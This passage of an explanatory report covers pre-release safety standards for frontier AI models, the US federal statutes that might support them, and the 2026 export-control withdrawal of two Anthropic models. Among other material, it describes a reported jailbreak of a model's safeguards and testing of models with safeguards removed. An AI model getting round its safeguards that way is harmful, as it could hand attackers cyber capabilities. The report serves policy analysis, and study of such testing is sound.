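# Pre-release safety standards for AI models: legal authority, drafting and testing

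## What a pre-release safety standard is

A pre-release safety standard is a requirement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or its developer's practices, must meet before the developer may release the model. Release means making a model available outside the company that developed it, whether to a few users or to everyone. The developer may run the model on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Other industries have had such standards for decades. In the United States, for example, a new car must meet every applicable safety standard before anyone may sell it. The AI standards concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least roughly as capable as the most advanced of their time.

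Safety is different from reliability, which means doing tasks correctly and consistently. A model that gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent whenever anyone asked would be reliable but very unsafe, while one that miscounts the objects in a photograph may only be annoying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers reliability under malfunctions and chemical and biological weapons under malicious use. The two properties overlap, since a filter that misses one dangerous request in ten has a reliability problem that affects safety. But they are tested differently, and a drafter has to know which one a standard is for.

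In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and helps industry write standards, does much of the technical work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The center has since changed its name, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models.

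### The stages at which a rule can apply

Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A regulator has little to test at this stage, so rules are usually based on the inputs to training. They commonly apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

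Further training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation when the model is used. A model that looked harmless after its initial training may therefore not remain so. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the developer OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

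Developers also add safeguards against misuse of a capable model, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. A rule at this stage can tie the strength of the safeguards to what the model can do, as OpenAI's own policy already does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company judged that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. That put Astra over a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

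A developer's staff use a model for weeks or months before any outsider sees it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal versions that comply with any request and may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Rules about release tend to miss this internal use because lawmakers modeled them on product law, where duties begin when a product reaches the market. One federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined had no enforcement mechanism for a model kept in-house, whatever the risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses, providers should also assess and reduce systemic risks during development. Whether EU law covers a model that never leaves the company is harder to settle.

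A limited preview, which gives the model to selected outside users before everyone else, already counts as a release, so it affects the timing of any review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other "trusted partners". That period ends when the preview begins, which may be well before the public launch.

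In a hosted release, the model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or take the model down. With open weights, the developer can't do any of this to copies that other people hold, and those people can try to remove the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists recall as one response to an unacceptable risk, but recalling published weights would have almost no effect. A standard for open weights therefore has to cover the model without its safeguards, and it has to be right before the weights are released.

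Developers keep changing models after release by training them further and connecting them to new tools, so a rule must also specify which updates require a new test. Kwon and Casper found that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not define which changes require new disclosures between regular reports. In the EU, providers decide for themselves whether a change is material.

### The seven parts of a complete standard

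US car-safety law is a good pattern for drafting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) explained in a notice on its test procedures that the statute calls for a "minimum standard" of performance stated in "objective terms". The agency's crash-protection rule caps certain injury measures, such as how far a test dummy's chest compresses. It separately describes the crash, at up to 35 miles per hour, in which the agency will take the measurements. The cap and the crash test are two of the seven parts a standard needs.

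Suppose a legislature wants to stop frontier models from helping a novice make a listed toxin. An invented standard might read as follows:

| Part | Provision in the toxin standard |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and every later version with new training, before it goes to anyone outside the developer |
| Property required | The model, with its safeguards on, must not materially raise a novice's chance of making any toxin on a published list |
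| Test method | Novices, split at random into two groups, try to make a harmless stand-in substance in a supervised laboratory; one group has the internet, the other has the internet and the model |
| Pass mark | The group with the model succeeds no more than five percentage points more often |
| Who supplies the evidence | A laboratory that the agency picks and the developer pays |
| Who decides | The head of the agency, within 30 days of receiving the results |
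| What follows a failure | No release; daily fines for releasing anyway; an order to withdraw a hosted model already on offer |

Without the first row, a developer could call its model a research prototype, or an old model with a small update, and no official could show otherwise. If the second row required only that the model be "safe", the laboratory would not know what to measure, and the developer could respond to a question about toxins with good scores on tests of something else.

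A vague test method can lead a court to strike down part of a safety standard, as happened with an early airbag rule. In 1971 the US government required cars to protect passengers automatically in a crash, and it measured protection with dummies. Manufacturers objected that the dummy's specification was too vague to give consistent results. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the agency conceded the point and promised not to act on a failed government test if the manufacturer's own test had gone well and the dummies could explain the difference. The court found the dummy "not objective as required by the Act", in the words of a later Sixth Circuit opinion, and struck down the paragraph that specified it. The toxin standard uses novices to measure a model's safety, as the airbag rule used dummies to measure a car's. If one laboratory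 recruits biology students and another recruits accountants, the same model may pass in one place and fail in the other. A standard method for such experiments, called uplift studies, is still at the draft stage. NIST asked for public comment on a draft in late November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Without a pass mark, a measured rise of three percentage points does not determine whether a model meets the standard. The mark also has to suit the test. If each group has 100 people and about 10 per cent succeed without the model, the margin of error is roughly eight points either side of the measured difference, so the trial cannot reliably distinguish a five-point rise from none. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 280 people per group. The drafter must also decide how to treat the remaining uncertainty. Requiring the whole margin to lie below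 the pass mark will fail some harmless models, while requiring only the measured difference to lie below it will let some dangerous ones pass.

If a standard doesn't specify where the evidence will come from, the agency has to ask for a model it may have no right to see. Relying wholly on the developer for evidence is also a problem. Kwon and Casper note that California receives summaries of risk without the underlying test data and has no independent means of checking them. Testers also need good access to the model. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. For the toxin standard, a laboratory would want both a version like this and the one with full safeguards, because the difference between them indicates how much damage a successful jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) could do.

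Someone must then decide by a fixed date whether the model passed. Otherwise the developer can declare that it passed, or an agency that dislikes the result can delay its decision for a year. Failure must also have consequences, or the developer can release the model anyway. For cars, the U.S. Code (2023) prohibits selling vehicles that do not comply, and has further sections on notices and remedies for those already sold.

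### Five ways to control release

Governments can control the release of AI models more or less strictly. The lightest control is a publication duty, under which the developer must disclose certain information but may release the model whatever the information shows. For example, new cars in the United States carry a window sticker with safety information, as PolicyRisk notes. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, falls mostly into this category. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies some power to verify their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

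Under notification with a waiting period, the developer tells the authority what it plans to release, waits a set time, and goes ahead unless the authority objects. Makers of many medical devices must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before marketing, according to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*. This example is an imperfect match because the makers must also wait for a letter clearing the device, which makes the procedure close to approval.

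Under self-certification, the developer declares that its product meets the standard and is responsible if it does not. The United States regulates car safety this way. NHTSA does not approve cars in advance; it buys new cars that manufacturers have already certified and tests them. A manufacturer may base its certification on simulations or engineering analysis, provided it takes reasonable care. This allows for designs that the drafters of a test did not anticipate. For example, one NHTSA procedure uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so it cannot be run on a driverless car that has no steering wheel. In 2016 the agency took the view that manufacturers could not certify a car that the agency could not test, but it reversed that position in 2020. Because frontier models change faster than cars, a government that relies on self-certification for them will sooner face designs that its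 tests cannot handle.

An emergency stop lets an authority halt a release, or withdraw a product already in use, when it finds a serious danger. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. For AI, this power is most useful against hosted models, because open weights are hard to recall once people have downloaded them.

Prior approval is the strictest form of pre-release standard, because a developer cannot release a product until the authority approves it. The riskiest medical devices need this approval, which, according to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, requires valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a version for AI called "release gate regulation". If independent tests did not show that a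 model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

The ranking is rough, since a long waiting period can cost a developer more than a quick approval. Governments also combine the methods. Cars, for example, carry a sticker and a manufacturer's certificate, and can be recalled.

### Binding and voluntary standards

A standard is binding when the law attaches a consequence to breaking it. A voluntary standard can be worded more precisely than a statute and still not be binding. NIST's AI standards and CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and NIST describes the leading companies as partners who come for help in evaluating their models before release. The June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, and it states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become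 Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) points out that deviating from the order carries no legal penalty. It also acknowledges that voluntary rules are quick to write and draw companies into the drafting. Voluntary rules can become binding later, when a legislature adopts one in a statute or a buyer writes it into a contract.

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that sets a pre-release safety standard for frontier models, although the government held back releases during the year by other means. Its newest arrangement is a set of voluntary pledges by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form a safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards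 for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

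## Finding a power in existing US federal statutes

Without a statute written for the purpose, an official who wants more than pledges from frontier developers must find the power in a law that Congress passed for something else. Apart from export control law, which has its own licensing system, the candidates range from the Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, to the rules for medical devices. For each, the official needs to know what the government may demand and from whom, whether it can make a developer test a model or hand one over for testing, and whether it can stop a release.

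### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to let the government get what it needed for defence from private industry. The Act originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The Act therefore no longer offers a way to seize a model outright. The remaining titles are Title I on contracts, Title III on funding, and Title VII on information and other matters.

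Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of its other orders. Agencies used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Institute for Law & AI, 2024). An agency could in theory place a priority order for early access to a new model and then test it. But the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, which arguably includes an unreleased model. Bullock and colleagues point out that a president might override this exception, because it is in the regulations and not in the Act. A priority order also wouldn't require the developer to turn other customers away, since a hosted model can serve many at once.

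Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Bullock and colleagues describe how this could become a partial licensing system. The Commerce Department would give scarce AI chips only to companies that met its requirements, or would order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models. They call the idea "unprecedentedly aggressive", and no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Chips might qualify, but a trained model is hard to call scarce because anyone who holds the weights can easily copy them.

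Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government pays companies to produce more, through purchases, subsidies and loans. In October 2026, for example, the U.S. Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*). An agency could make safety testing a condition of such funding, but this would bind only the developers that took the money.

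Title VII is the most useful part of the Act for a pre-release standard, because section 705 lets the president demand information. He may require reports and inspect "the books, records, and other writings, premises, or property" of any person when he thinks it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. He may also collect information for studies of an industry. The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. Bullock and colleagues report that the department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

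In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used section 705 in a new way. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly the most advanced models at the time, to report their training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring these reports, though it published almost nothing about what companies had to send. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement gave the government access to test results but no authority over whether a developer could release a model.

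Bullock and colleagues find two objections to the order's legality weak. Critics said that AI was no national emergency, but section 705 doesn't require one. Critics also said that the DPA is about production and not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues argue that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining the parts. They cite a 2018 Commerce survey of suppliers for the C-17 military transport aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical and computer security. They were more concerned that the duty had no end date, whereas earlier surveys had captured an industry at one moment. They also note that President George H.W. Bush objected in 1992 that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later.

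Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the fullest case against Biden's order. Section 705 exists to help administer the DPA, and the DPA exists to secure supplies for national defence, so Mehra argues that the president cannot use section 705 to gather information about any subject that concerns him. Mehra accepts that the Act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure from physical and computer attacks. But Mehra objects that the order dealt with speculative future threats, and with harms such as fraud, discrimination and job losses that have no direct connection to defence.

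This is a good argument against much of the 2023 order, but it would be weaker against a narrow demand made now. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that when AISI tested Anthropic's model Mythos, it could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. A demand for such a model's cyberattack test results is obviously connected to protecting power grids and banks, but it would still be a demand for information. Section 705 contains no power to forbid a sale, and it is doubtful that a right to inspect "property" includes a right to run new tests on an unreleased model.

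Section 708, also in Title VII, gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out a voluntary agreement made with the president's approval. Rival developers could use it to agree on common safety tests, or even on a pause, without fear of being prosecuted as a cartel, but no company would have to join.

Most of the DPA is temporary and, as of 5 December 2026, will expire in less than a week unless Congress extends it. A stopgap funding act moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the act's text on GovInfo. The act became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on another stopgap by the end of November, although one senator on the appropriations committee expected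 a funding extension into February or March. Such an extension would keep the DPA in force only if it included a clause extending the DPA, as the September act did.

The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but companies still had to carry out existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few sections that never expire, which include the one on voluntary agreements but not section 705, the one on information. A reporting duty based on section 705 could therefore lose its legal basis because of a budget dispute unrelated to AI.

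### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. Unlike the DPA, it includes a power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. To use that power, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates mainly outside the United States, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Even then, the power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest.

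An American developer that sells its own model to Americans may present neither the foreign threat nor the foreign interest in property that IEEPA requires. The government could argue that foreign hackers are the threat and that foreign shareholders or customers have the interest. A court would then have to accept that these connections justify control over the whole release, including domestic sales. IEEPA is much better suited to measures against foreign users. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on it to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models.

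Congress has also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. It added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on the exemption when he blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok. Model weights are files of numbers and a chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a developer would claim the exemption for both. The government would reply that a model able to break into computers is a tool and not a publication. It could also point out that the exemption doesn't protect material under certain export controls.

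IEEPA orders are also hard to apply to open weights. They usually forbid dealings with particular people or in particular property, but a developer that posts free weights for anyone to download has no buyer to refuse. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, likewise argues that open-source AI escapes American restrictions on investment because people can use it without a transaction.

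The Communications Act of 1934 is a more distant possibility. Section 606(c) lets the president close radio stations, and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, after proclaiming a war or other national emergency. Bullock and colleagues include it because those devices could conceivably include computers and servers, which would let the president shut down a data centre, but they think this use is unlikely. The section covers only devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, which fits transmitters rather than servers. Ball and Frazier dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act because courts would probably reject the stretched readings required.

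### How courts now read broad statutes

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered if that interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that "property" in section 705 includes an unreleased model, a court could consider its reasons but would not have to defer to them.

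Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an official discretion, and courts then check that he stayed within its limits. Words such as "appropriate" often signal this discretion. Section 705 uses that word and adds that the president may act "in his discretion", so a demand for reports has a fairly strong legal basis. IEEPA also gives the president a wide choice of measures, but only once he has met its conditions about foreign threats and foreign property.

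The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. Requiring five or six companies to report test results they already have would hardly count as major, but an order holding back the main products of some of the country's most valuable companies probably would.

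The tariff case tested how far this applies in an emergency. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" importation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things the president may do, and raising revenue is not among them.

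The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it, noting that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and said emergency statutes get no exception. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the doctrine as now looking "more tenuous". The law firm Venable (2026) notes that two older questions also remain open: what counts as vast significance, and whether the doctrine is a separate rule or just one aid to reading a statute.

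The split is little reassurance for an official, because the three dissenters in the tariff case had all joined the 2022 power plant opinion and may well apply the doctrine to a domestic industry. The majority's reading of the text is less of a problem for AI than it was for tariffs, because an order to stop a release would rest on the words "prevent or prohibit", which IEEPA contains. But the history would count against the president again if he used a sanctions law to control what an American company sells at home.

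### Consumer protection, standards, purchasing and sector laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. If a developer promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. Voluntary commitments therefore have some legal force, at least when they are public. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This can include injury that criminals inflict by exploiting a company's practices. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak security that hackers had exploited.

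The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for an industry study, and it can ask a court to block a practice that is about to break the law. In principle, it could therefore go to court before a model is released, but it would have to persuade a judge that the release was unfair without a standard for how safe a model must be. Most of its remedies come after harm. In 2023, for example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Bullock and colleagues think the FTC is unlikely to license models but may help the government keep track of them.

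NIST has the technical knowledge to write a standard but no power to impose one. The framework for managing AI risks that Congress told it to produce is voluntary. CAISI, as part of NIST, has the same limits.

Ball and Frazier propose building on CAISI's testing agreements by having developers give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If the tests revealed a serious cyber threat, the plan would not prevent the release, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could spend money from an existing response fund to help towns, hospitals and small businesses protect themselves. CISA's director would first have to find that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. That condition is hard to apply to an unreleased model, since the danger is real but there may be no specific incident to identify.

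The government can be stricter as a customer. An agency may refuse to buy a model unless the developer has tested it in a specified way, allowed an outside laboratory to repeat the tests, and promised to report later changes. If the developer breaks the contract, the agency can end it. But a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the sale and still release the model to everyone else, so the conditions influence developers only to the extent that they want federal business.

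There is also a limit to what the government can require of contractors. The main statute on federal purchasing lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system. When President Biden used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' staff, three federal appeals courts upheld injunctions against the requirement. The statute clearly supports a rule about the safety of a model that an agency is buying, but a rule that a contractor must never release an untested model to anyone looks more like the vaccine requirement.

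Some US statutes require full prior approval in particular sectors, such as medical devices. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. But a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. If a company builds a tool for reading chest X-rays on top of a general model, the FDA can review the tool, while the general model goes on sale without review, even if many people ask it about their X-rays.

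Laws on dangerous weapons have a similar gap. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosing certain secrets about nuclear weapons, and other statutes forbid knowingly helping to develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer that released a model for general use would rarely have the knowledge these statutes require. Bullock and colleagues rate the biological and chemical weapons laws as unlikely tools for oversight, and the Atomic Energy Act as a somewhat unlikely one without new legislation.

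### Where the legal analyses disagree

Ball and Frazier conclude that the president probably cannot force developers to submit to vetting. Two years earlier, Bullock and colleagues had called the DPA, IEEPA, funding conditions and the FTC's powers "particularly promising". The two findings are mostly compatible, because Bullock and colleagues were looking for powers that might contribute to licensing chips, training and release, and they deliberately included long shots. Their short answer to whether existing law could support the whole system was "no".

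Their ratings estimate how likely the government is to use each power, and expressly do not estimate how a lawsuit would end, since that would depend on the details. They rate the use of Title I "reasonably likely", but a court could still rule against it.

The main disagreement is about section 705. Ball and Frazier regard Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the DPA, useful for finding weak points in supply chains, and they think using it to govern frontier models is inconsistent with that minor role. Bullock and colleagues give more weight to the breadth of the wording. They disagree partly because Ball and Frazier are considering demands for access to the model itself, while Bullock and colleagues are defending demands for reports about it.

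Bullock and colleagues have the better argument about reports. Congress left it to the president to decide what information is necessary, and a model's ability to attack infrastructure is relevant to defence even on Mehra's narrower reading. Ball and Frazier are probably right about access, because inspecting a company's records and property usually means much less than making it hand over an unreleased product for weeks of experiments. A developer could also comply with every demand under section 705, report an alarming result, and still release the model immediately.

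| Statute or power | What the government can demand, and from whom | Can it compel testing? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Priority for federal orders, from US companies; in theory, control over who gets scarce chips | Doubtful; perhaps through a priority order for access | No direct power |
| DPA Title III | Conditions on federal money, from companies that accept it | Only by contract | No, beyond what the contract says |
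| DPA Title VII | Reports, records and inspections, from any person, for purposes of the Act | Existing results, probably; new tests or access to a model, doubtful | No |
| IEEPA | Limits on dealings in property with a foreign interest, after an emergency declaration | Perhaps, as a condition of a licence | In theory; the foreign-interest rule and the information exemption are serious obstacles |
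| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closure of radio stations and certain devices in an emergency | No | Only on a very stretched reading |
| FTC Act | Honest claims and fair practices, from most companies; answers for industry studies | Usually only in a settlement or order after a violation | Only through a court or an FTC order, case by case |
| NIST's mandate | Nothing; it offers standards and testing to those who want them | No | No |
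| Federal purchasing | Contract terms, from companies that sell to the government | Yes, as a condition of sale | It can refuse to buy, but others still can |
| FDA device law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, from makers of medical devices | Yes, for the device | Yes, for the device; not for the general model behind it |

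## How the US government held back releases in 2026

Export control law gave the US government a way to stop releases that other statutes did not easily provide. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw two frontier models that were already on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Both happened within a month of an executive order whose text authorised no licensing of AI models.

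### Testing agreements and an executive order

In early May, the government still relied on developers' consent to test their models. CAISI announced three new testing agreements on 5 May, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) described the result as a practical checkpoint but not "a hard legal gate". A developer could skip the tests without breaking the law, though it might look careless.

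The White House was by then preparing a more formal measure, an executive order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attributes the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. President Trump postponed one version in May and signed another, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The signed version shortened the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

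The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures how good a model is at cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting several other officials. The order doesn't name NIST's director as one of those officials, although CAISI has experience testing frontier models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model, ask whether the model is covered, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

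This falls well short of a safety standard. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a toxin would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. A high score leads to an invitation to share the model, but no score prevents a release, and the order does not make any official responsible for approving releases.

The order's disclaimer of licensing, in section 3(c), covers only section 3, because it begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". Officials cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give to agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export controls ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so no developer could have sued over the disclaimer.

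Lawyers quickly saw that the order might matter more than the word "voluntary" suggested. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial review system it created. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

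### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest and most powerful models, Mythos 5 and the general-use Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

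The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused.

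Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on monitoring users to catch the rest.

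Both sides accept that someone got past the safeguards but disagree about how much harm this made possible. Neither account settles this. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and Sacks's description of a cyber weapon leaves open whether the model added anything to what attackers could already do. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

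According to Anthropic, the US government and others tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A developer could therefore cooperate with pre-release testing and still lose its product days or weeks later, because the government had never defined a passing result.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were not seriously frightened by the model but were continuing a feud over its military use. The theory looked weaker two weeks later, when the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. But a political motive is hard to rule out when an official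 can act by private letter without publishing a reason.

### Is using a model an export?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, BIS controls exports of products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It can add an item to a public control list, but it can act faster with an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that BIS does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send a letter, although they review ordinary licence applications.

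Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that Fable's and Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person in every country, and the provision is a weak basis for cutting off, for example, a software developer in Canada.

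The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This power suits a powerful new model better because it does not depend on who the user is. But it still covers only exports, so the government would have to show that Anthropic was exporting technology when it let foreigners use its models. That depends on whether the controlled item is the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

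*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a model's weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration had briefly put the weights of some models on the export control list, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix its safeguards.

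A model's answers could also count as technology, because the regulations define the term as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might meet that definition, and giving the code to a user would clearly count as releasing it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. It did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items they would help someone make. A control based on dangerous answers would not cover someone who asks Fable to summarise a contract, unless the safeguards were so poor that only a complete ban could prevent the dangerous answers.

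The letter restricted access, which is where the government's case is weakest. An export normally means sending something abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, even without sending anything abroad.

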